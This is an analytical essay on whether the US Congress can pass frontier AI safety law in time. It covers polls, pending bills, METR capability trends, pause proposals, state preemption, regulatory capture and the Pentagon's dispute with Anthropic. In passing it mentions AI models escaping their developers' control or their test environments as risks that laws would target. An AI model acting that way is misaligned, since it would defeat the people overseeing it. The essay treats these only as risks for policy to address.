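Public opinion has moved strongly towards regulation. A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that most Republicans also wanted the government to make human control a high priority, though only about half of them thought AI was moving too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

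Hardly anyone opposes keeping AI under human control, and the question didn't ask what people would give up for it. How people vote is a harder test of their support. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their House vote. That is high for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that it was the lowest of the five issues listed, far behind government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%). The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about human extinction would have given the same answer.

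The electricity bills probably mattered more. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, including 52% of Republicans. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. A member of Congress could satisfy most of these voters with a law on water and power prices, without addressing frontier safety.

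Congress could still pass an AI law even though voters give the issue low priority, since it passes many laws that decide few elections. A member who expects some reward and no punishment for supporting a bill may well support it. Because of the polls, members probably no longer fear that voters would punish them for regulating AI, but the polls give senators no strong reason to spend months negotiating a bill.

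### Allies and rivals in Congress

Some Republicans in Congress now support AI safety bills. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and the AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican co-author, Nathaniel Moran. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, according to Kasanmascheff. Moran also co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write bills and advise Congress quickly after an AI incident.

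Most of this support is in the House, where Democrats will not need it, while votes are harder to find in the Senate. The caucus also resembles an earlier House task force on AI, a bipartisan group of 24 members that Obernolte chaired and Lieu co-chaired. The two men later introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which has not had a markup.

Developers are less united against federal rules than most industries facing regulation. Leaders of some frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and Anthropic wants a statute that would let government block unsafe models. It is unclear how much oversight the others would accept. Stricter laws in more states would make federal rules more attractive to developers, and Democrats will have 30 governorships next year, six more than now. Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about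 federal legislation than a year ago, partly because several states had begun passing AI laws.

Democrats still have to decide who will write a federal AI law. Many committees have authority over some part of AI policy, and their leaders guard it because it gives them influence over bills, hearings and companies. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee and Chris Van Hollen a joint panel with the House. Van Hollen then lost the December 1 contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on the idea.

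A special panel might produce one coherent bill, but it would take time to set up, and the existing committees could still block its work. Without a panel, several committees may advance separate bills that put different agencies in charge. The Kill Switch Act would give the job to Homeland Security and the FRONTIER Act would give it to Commerce, while Bernie Sanders' bill would pause advanced development until Congress had created a new agency. The House Energy and Commerce Committee is already very busy, with 1,477 measures before it in this Congress by June.

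The Democrats also disagree about how much to ask for. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design better ones. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, prefers a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Trahan may proceed with her revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. The resulting bill could be better and pass the House easily, but losing its Republican author would make it harder to pass the Senate. The same majority also plans to investigate Nvidia, chip sales and the administration's ties to technology companies. Those hearings may uncover useful facts, but they will take up the time of the same members and staff and probably make Republicans less willing to cooperate.

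### The likeliest routes

**The lame-duck session.** Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before January 3. His election as chairman of the House Democratic caucus should help the bill next year, but Republicans control the calendar until then and the bill has had no markup, so Congress looks very unlikely to pass a federal safety duty this month. The chip measures look much more likely to pass, and Eastland reports that negotiators expected to release the defence bill within days. Both parties support the chip measures because they distrust China, but that distrust would not help a domestic safety law.

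Congress will probably take up the defence bill for fiscal year 2028 during 2027. The bill could plausibly include duties clearly connected to national security, such as protecting model weights or letting the government test for cyberattack abilities. The president usually wants a defence bill badly enough to accept parts he dislikes. But committee leaders can still refuse their consent to these provisions, and the White House can press for their removal, as it did with the GAIN AI Act.

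**A narrow law on incident reports** already has support. The idea is in the FRONTIER Act, a policy framework from the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and a plan from the business group Leadership Now Project. Trump's main objection hardly applies to it, but it would reduce risk less than audits or emergency powers would.

Democrats could strike a wider bargain by trading something the White House or industry wants, most obviously limits on state AI laws, for audits and stronger federal powers. The deal might also include protections for children, since a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on children's online safety in December 2025. A large package can attract more votes but also more objections, and Lieu has already said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal standards.

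There seems to be no published estimate of the probability that Congress will impose safety duties on frontier developers. Steinhauser's forecast covers only the chip measures, and Purser sees "real dealmaking potential" but gives no number. On this evidence, a narrow reporting law before January 2029 seems about as likely as not, and a law letting the federal government block releases seems unlikely unless Trump changes his mind.

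If a reporting law already has that much support, one more advocate may have little effect on whether it passes. They could have more effect on its text, for instance by persuading the drafters to cover accidents that begin in a company's own tests, as the Hugging Face breach did.

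## Can policy move fast enough?

A safety law reduces risk only if it takes effect before the danger arrives. After Congress passes one, an agency still has to write the rules and companies have to comply, while developers keep releasing more capable models. So someone who expects Congress to act can still give a low value to T, the chance that a policy arrives in time and lasts.

### How long government takes

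The times vary so much that an average would mean little. The table mixes actual times with deadlines from bills that have not passed.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Event or bill to law | PATRIOT Act (2001) | 45 days after the September 11 attacks |
| Event or bill to law | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | 11 months after senators introduced the first version |
| Law to working duty | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | 90 days to issue rules |
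| Law to working duty | TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal of images by platforms | 12 months |
| Law to working duty | FRONTIER Act, first licensed audit | More than 18 months if each stage takes its full time |
| Law to working duty | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | 42 months to issue rules |
| Rule to enforcement | Chip rental rule of November 2026 | In force after three days |
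| Rule to enforcement | Listing of Megaspeed under the chip controls | About two years after the investigation began |

The 2022 law on cyber incidents is the closest precedent for an AI reporting law. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same period the FRONTIER Act uses. Congress gave the responsible agency two years to propose rules and another 18 months to finish them, but the agency missed the final deadline in October 2025.

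Eighteen months from bill to working rule would therefore be quick. Even the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which hardly anyone in Congress opposed, took 23 months from its first introduction to the date platforms had to comply.

The Kill Switch Act's 90-day deadline would be very tight. Public comment takes at least 30 days, which would leave Homeland Security only 60 to write the proposal, get it through White House review and respond to the comments. The department could try to skip the comment stage, but companies could challenge that in court.

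### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes the task's difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

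The time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The measured rate depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

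With a four-month doubling time, an 18-month delay contains 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, which is growth by a factor of about 23 (2^4.5). The table repeats this calculation for other delays and doubling times. The eight-month column shows the result if progress slows by half.

| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Every four months | Every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
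| 18 months | 71 times | 23 times | 4.8 times |
| Three years | About 5,100 times | 512 times | 23 times |

Until the November update, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a model started with a 16-hour horizon and that horizon grew 23-fold, the model could do half the tasks that take a skilled person about nine working weeks. With 512-fold growth, it could do half the tasks that take about four working years. Nobody has measured anything like that, so the three-year row mainly shows how quickly an extrapolation can go far beyond the evidence.

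The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

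The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

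The calculation also doesn't directly measure danger or performance in ordinary work. METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam makes a broader criticism using data from inside AI companies. He says AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's tests had implied tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

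A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months each it would delay a given level of ability by 20 months. That would give Congress useful extra time, but the gap would matter much more if real-world progress were also slower. Naam thinks it is, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a different impression. In March, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. In October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could do at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, although that rate was still low. Progress seems to be fast on tasks that agents complete only some of the time, and slower on tasks that people can trust them to do unsupervised.

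These rates matter most for laws that depend on what models can do. A list of required tests might be out of date after 4.5 doublings, but a duty to report stolen weights would still be just as useful. Companies may also start complying before a deadline, particularly if they expect the law to last.

### What the forecasts imply for policy work

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, expects very capable AI soon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Mid-2028 is about six months before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

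By November 10 the group had become more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also put the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

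The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that it was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. No figure from 1.3 to 3 times would have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

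Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect from AI by November. This error suggests the group had been too conservative, but a model that missed so badly is also a shaky basis for a new date. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear extreme risks mostly think those risks are a few years away.

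Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think its effects will take decades to spread through society. That would give Congress time to pass a law and then correct it.

Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged at the end of June 2027. The Under Secretary would have until late December to set minimum requirements, and developers would need safety plans by June 2028. The first audits by licensed verifiers would probably not begin until 2029. Those audits would be too late for systems that arrive in 2027 or 2028, but if such systems arrived only in 2050, the government would have about two decades to improve the audits.

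If the crucial systems arrive before 2029, the most useful work is with people who already have authority. They need tests they can run now, a way to act on the results, and plans for an emergency shutdown. The Fable 5 letter showed that the Commerce Department can stop access to a model within days, so a careful procedure for using that power might achieve more than another bill. If the systems arrive much later, advocates have time to build a competent agency, train auditors and pass a durable statute, and new civil servants have time to reach senior posts.

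A comparison with invented numbers shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose an executive order takes effect immediately but has only a 30% chance of surviving beyond January 2029. A statute takes effect in January 2029 and has an 80% chance of lasting. If q is the probability that the danger arrives before then, the two values of T are

order: q + 0.3 × (1 − q)

statute: 0.8 × (1 − q).

If q is 10%, the order scores 37% and the statute 72%. If q is 50%, the order scores 65% and the statute 40%. The scores are equal when q is one third. Two people could therefore agree entirely about politics and still support different policies because they disagree about AI. However, the comparison favours the order because it assumes that existing law allows the president to do as much as Congress could.

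80,000 Hours gives similar career advice. If the key decisions will come within three to five years, it suggests fellowships, jobs on congressional staff, and shorter master's degrees instead of long doctorates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi writes that a superhuman AI researcher is less likely than not in 2027, but that he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when AI takes longer. Adding staff to CAISI, the federal testing centre, avoids both problems fairly well, because the centre could use them immediately and would still need them in 2040.

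### Is it too early to write the rules?

Legislators write laws for the dangers they can see. If the danger changes, the law may burden people without protecting them from the new threat. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid laws of 2016 and 2018, which mostly failed to address illegally made fentanyl.

But in 2016, fentanyl and other synthetic opioids were already killing more Americans than prescription opioids were, so Congress was late to recognise the change. The 2018 law also targeted fentanyl by requiring the Postal Service to collect electronic data on parcels from abroad, to help inspectors find drugs. The example is therefore a poor argument for waiting and a better one for watching the danger closely and being able to change the response quickly.

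AI bills can become outdated even faster. The Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach exposed the weakness of that exclusion before anyone introduced the bill.

One remedy is for Congress to set the aim in the statute and let an agency decide the details. The agency can then revise its rules without a new law, although the chip controls show that even this can take years. Congress also has to delegate the power clearly, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Even then, an agency whose leaders oppose regulation can leave the power unused.

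Thresholds that officials can update would deal with part of the problem. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold can only go up. A better rule would let officials raise or lower the threshold, with published reasons, and let them cover a model because of what it can do.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. This limits the harm from a mistake, but it can also end a useful law. If the filibuster remained, supporters would need 60 Senate votes again, perhaps after memories of the last accident had faded. Sunset clauses also don't guarantee a proper review. Congress set expiry dates for many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, then made most of them permanent in 2006. For AI, it might be safer to make the basic reporting duty and testing authority permanent and let only the most intrusive powers expire.

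### Policy windows

Congress sometimes acts quickly after a shock. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about Chicago's meatpacking plants, came out in February 1906, and Congress passed new meat and food safety laws about four months later. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. 80,000 Hours concludes that people need expertise and contacts before such an opportunity arises, because they may be too late if they start building them afterwards.

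Preparation seems to have mattered in these cases. Congress had been considering food safety bills for more than two decades before *The Jungle*, and the Justice Department had wanted some of the PATRIOT Act's powers before September 11. The shocks gave legislators a reason to adopt proposals that already existed.

Congress took much longer to act on tobacco. 80,000 Hours says it restricted cigarette advertising nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. The gap is about six years if measured from the Surgeon General's January 1964 report to the April 1970 law that banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. Either way, strong evidence of mass death did not lead to quick restrictions. A wealthy industry opposed them and millions of people liked its product, and in both respects AI resembles tobacco more than terrorism.

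House members introduced two major safety bills on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Drafts of both already existed, which makes the speed less impressive. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee. On December 4, 136 days after the disclosure, no statute imposed safety duties on frontier developers, whereas Congress had finished its work by the same point in 1906.

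Outside Congress, the White House and six companies had signed a voluntary accord, but the closest thing to a successful policy window involved chips. Journalists revealed the Nvidia scandal on October 29, and by early December congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for the defence package. Those bills were already written, concerned a foreign rival that both parties distrust, and could be attached to a must-pass bill. The frontier safety bills were also already written but lacked the other two advantages.

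Believers in policy windows can reply that the Hugging Face breach killed nobody and that a worse accident would have more effect. That is plausible, but they could say the same after every failure. A fairer test would be whether Congress imposed safety duties within six months of an AI accident that clearly caused deaths. If it didn't, the argument for preparing bills and waiting for a crisis would look much weaker. The approach also assumes that a smaller disaster will come before a catastrophe and leave time to respond.

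### Pausing AI to give Congress time

Some advocates would rather slow AI than speed up Congress. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. According to the Associated Press, the campaign has a budget of at least $1 million and is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Irreplaceable's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation.

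Some AI forecasters and researchers also want a pause. Lifland and colleagues prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, wants a pause until work on alignment and security is much further ahead.

A pause could, in principle, help a great deal. Suppose a law takes 18 months and the time horizon doubles every four months. If developers stopped after six months and ability then stayed level, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 before the law took effect, instead of about 23. But researchers would probably keep finding better methods during the pause, and companies might keep buying chips, so progress could be unusually fast once the pause ended.

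The main difficulty is that a compulsory pause would itself need a new law, unless officials could find the authority in an existing one. Congress would have to pass the most demanding AI measure to get time for more modest ones. Trump could veto it, and he wants AI development to keep accelerating. A voluntary pause could start much sooner, but each company would have to trust its competitors to pause too, and Chinese developers would be free to continue.

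The original nuclear freeze campaign is a discouraging precedent on speed. It began in 1980, and the House did not pass a resolution until 1983, enough time for nine doublings at four months each. The resolution was non-binding, and the Senate did not adopt it. Neither superpower froze its arsenal, although some historians think the movement pushed President Reagan towards arms control.

A pause might also remove the pressure on Congress to act. Once development stopped, members could turn to more urgent business while companies lobbied to resume. A pause law could counter this by stating in advance what developers and the government must do before training restarts, such as proving that new models can't escape their test environments. But those conditions would be nearly as hard to write as the safety law itself, and Congress would have to agree on them before passing the pause.

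## Could federal action make matters worse?

Even a law passed in time can raise the risk. The leverage formula subtracts H, the harm to expect from the same effort, but the earlier examples gave H a small, invented value. Even 80,000 Hours, which recommends government work, warns that well-meaning officials may tie AI safety to one political camp, imply that somebody is managing the risks when nobody is, or suppress very useful technology. It adds that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. Other critics fear that a federal law would override better state laws, that AI companies would write the rules, or that the government would misuse its new powers.

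### The fight over state laws

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor leaves stricter state laws in force, while a ceiling does not. Because the binding safety duties on frontier developers now come mostly from states, a weak federal ceiling could leave people with less protection than they have today.

In 2025 the House passed a budget reconciliation bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025).

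President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order did not itself cancel any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts points out in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

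The Justice Department set up the task force in January. On April 24 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and finance. It argued that the law's discrimination rules violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. This appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department's statement did not mention the task force, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the intervention could well have resulted from Trump's order. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a version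 that EPIC considers much weaker.

In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, Constantin, 2026). In November it announced that a new Super Intelligence Task Force with broader duties would absorb its existing AI task force, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

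Neither the Colorado law nor the Minnesota law was about catastrophic risk. The administration may have had more effect on frontier safety through a letter about a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on this issue evidently did him little harm with Republican voters.

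On March 20 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 4 would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. The sponsors argued that duties such as audits and whistleblower protection belonged at the federal level, and their draft would have let state attorneys general enforce them. Brad Carson of the advocacy group ARI replied that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter from 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state measures in court.

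House sponsors have since narrowed their proposals to override state law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would displace state duties on developers in only three areas, and Trahan's November 19 outline would displace only laws weaker than the federal one. Ted Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a minimum standard states could exceed, Broadband Breakfast reports. The Senate draft described in September would still override state AI laws.

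There is a good argument for one national rule. A developer sells the same model in every state, and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Federal officials can use classified intelligence and order a nationwide halt, which no state can do. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, says the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in Washington on December 1, Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA said states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting requirements. He gave the example of online safety laws that require age verification while restricting the data needed for it.

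Schruers also worries about the cost to small businesses, but this hardly applies to laws that cover only the largest developers. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035 adds little to his case. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Requiring a company to report a stolen model would have little effect on how quickly a hospital or bank adopts AI.

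A ceiling could still be worth accepting if the federal law were much stronger than anything states have passed or would pass while it lasted. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said, and a ceiling could stop states from responding to new dangers in that time. A floor avoids most of this problem but creates a smaller one, because somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state required a public report within 15 days and Congress required a confidential one within 72 hours. A good floor would keep both duties, because the federal report would help officials respond faster and the state report would let outsiders check what had happened.

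### False reassurance

Rules can make people less careful. If the government tests a model and allows its release, the operators of power grids or laboratories may assume it is safe to connect to their systems. Suppose federal testing makes each use of a model 10% less likely to cause a disaster, but operators who trust the tests use the model 20% more. The total risk becomes

0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08

times what it was, so testing has raised the risk by 8%. In this invented example, the benefit disappears once use grows by more than about 11%.

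The Fable 5 episode shows how federal review could give false reassurance. The Commerce Secretary said that his department had helped to "analyze and approve" the model. A customer could easily take this to mean that the model was safe in general, although the dispute had been about one way of getting it to find and exploit software flaws. The secrecy of the White House testing framework adds to the danger, because the public knows that officials review models but does not know what they find.

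Congress may be just as easy to reassure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for AI rights, said in 2023 that people in Washington felt they would "get one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. If he was right, a weak law could use up the only chance to pass a stronger one, and H would have to include the value of the stronger law. But a weak law would not necessarily prevent a stronger one later. Congress passed opioid laws in both 2016 and 2018, and it has paid more attention to AI since 2023.

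There seems to be no direct evidence that federal AI policy has made people complacent. In September, almost three years after the government founded its testing institute, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. But most have probably never heard of the institute, so the poll can't show how they would react to a well-publicised federal approval.

The risk of false reassurance varies greatly between rules. Incident reports are more likely to cause alarm because they show that something went wrong, whereas a licence or a clean audit sounds like a guarantee. An agency can reduce this risk by publishing which abilities it tested, how long it spent and which weaknesses it failed to fix, though some of that information might help attackers.

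### Will the companies write their own rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when a law or agency ends up serving the industry it regulates. One way this happens is through fixed compliance costs. A cost of $20 million a year is 4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but only 0.04% for one with $50 billion. A large company may welcome a rule that costs it money because the rule hurts smaller competitors more.

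Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied that rules aimed only at frontier models would burden the richest developers and so help start-ups. Levine's reply works for a law with a high threshold, but Raji's objection still applies to companies just above the threshold and to any licensing law that covers smaller developers.

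The draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress is a test case. The table uses the terms in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which takes the coverage thresholds from a policy framework Anthropic published in June.

| Anthropic's proposal | Possible benefit to Anthropic | Possible benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Cover developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Companies just above the threshold find compliance harder | Start-ups are exempt and Anthropic is not |
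| Require tests, safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside evaluations | Competitors with weaker practices have to spend more to catch up | Every large developer has to meet a minimum |
| Let only the Commerce Department seek a halt, by asking a federal judge in Washington | Officials find it harder to stop Anthropic's products | A judge can block an arbitrary order |
| Override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | States can't impose stricter duties in those areas | Developers follow one standard |

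The judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Under such a law, Commerce could probably not have taken Fable 5 offline with a letter. This limit would clearly benefit Anthropic, but it would also be a reasonable protection for any company that received an unexplained order. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model first and face most court challenges later.

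The same clause can serve both safety and regulatory capture, so the text of the draft can't settle whether it is an attempt at capture. What happens to the bill in Congress would be better evidence. I would be suspicious if a threshold moved to exclude a particular company with no safety reason, or if a company praised a duty in public while its lobbyists weakened it in private. If regulators then enforced the law against competitors but not against the company that backed the bill, for the same conduct, that would be even stronger evidence.

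A company's support for a clause that burdens it more than its competitors would be evidence to the contrary. Trahan's floor is an early test, because to support it Anthropic would have to give up its own draft's override of stricter state laws.

### Politicisation

A proposal can fail, or pass in a worse form, because people associate it with a political camp or a rich donor. AI policy could come to be seen this way. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators who led work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

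Raji and Venkatasubramanian said the network was drawing attention away from harms that AI already caused, such as bias and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the conflict of interest, since fellows might help write laws affecting companies with ties to their funder, Open Philanthropy. It had given OpenAI $30 million, one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

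Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that its grant to OpenAI was not an investment. Both pointed out that other organisations also fund congressional technology fellows, and federal law allows it. However, Politico found a 2022 document saying the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the fellowship valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

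None of this shows that a fellow wrote a bad law or acted for a company, but it does show why disclosure matters. Even good advice loses value if a senator later feels that someone hid its source. The report also complicates the prioritisers' case for placing experts in government. Because Congress had few technical staff of its own, each fellow could have a lot of influence, but critics could also describe a small programme as a takeover.

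AI policy has become more partisan in some respects since then. When the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, a senior official said the state's law would "infect" products with "woke DEI ideology". Advocates of frontier safety had little to do with that law, but voters who hear about "AI regulation" may not distinguish it from frontier safety proposals. But Republicans co-wrote both of the main House safety bills, and Fiefia won his primary after the White House attacked his own bill. So politicisation has made progress harder, but AI safety has not yet become one party's cause.

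### A government that can command frontier AI

The government could use its power over AI companies to make them less careful, although most safety proposals assume it would make them more so. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026. The department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 26 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said officials had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove those limits.

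The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The department had a serious argument that elected officials and the law, not a private supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. People who fear unaccountable AI companies may find this persuasive. But there is little law on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, so "any lawful purpose" permits a great deal. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is also worrying, because President Biden had used the same law to require companies to report safety tests, and now it was being used to threaten a company for keeping its safeguards.

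New laws could increase this danger. An official with the power to halt a model could use it to punish a company that refused a military contract, and secrecy would make the abuse hard to detect. Testing carries a smaller version of the same risk, because the early access that developers may give the government under the June order could help the National Security Agency attack foreign systems as well as protect American ones. 80,000 Hours sees significant potential for harm in Defense Department work and has recommended few jobs there.

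Such abuse is possible without a safety law, because the government made its threats against Anthropic under existing law. A good statute might even reduce the danger by requiring published reasons, time limits and quick review by a judge. These protections would delay an emergency order, so Congress might let officials act at once but require them to justify the order in court within days.

### When nobody knows the sign

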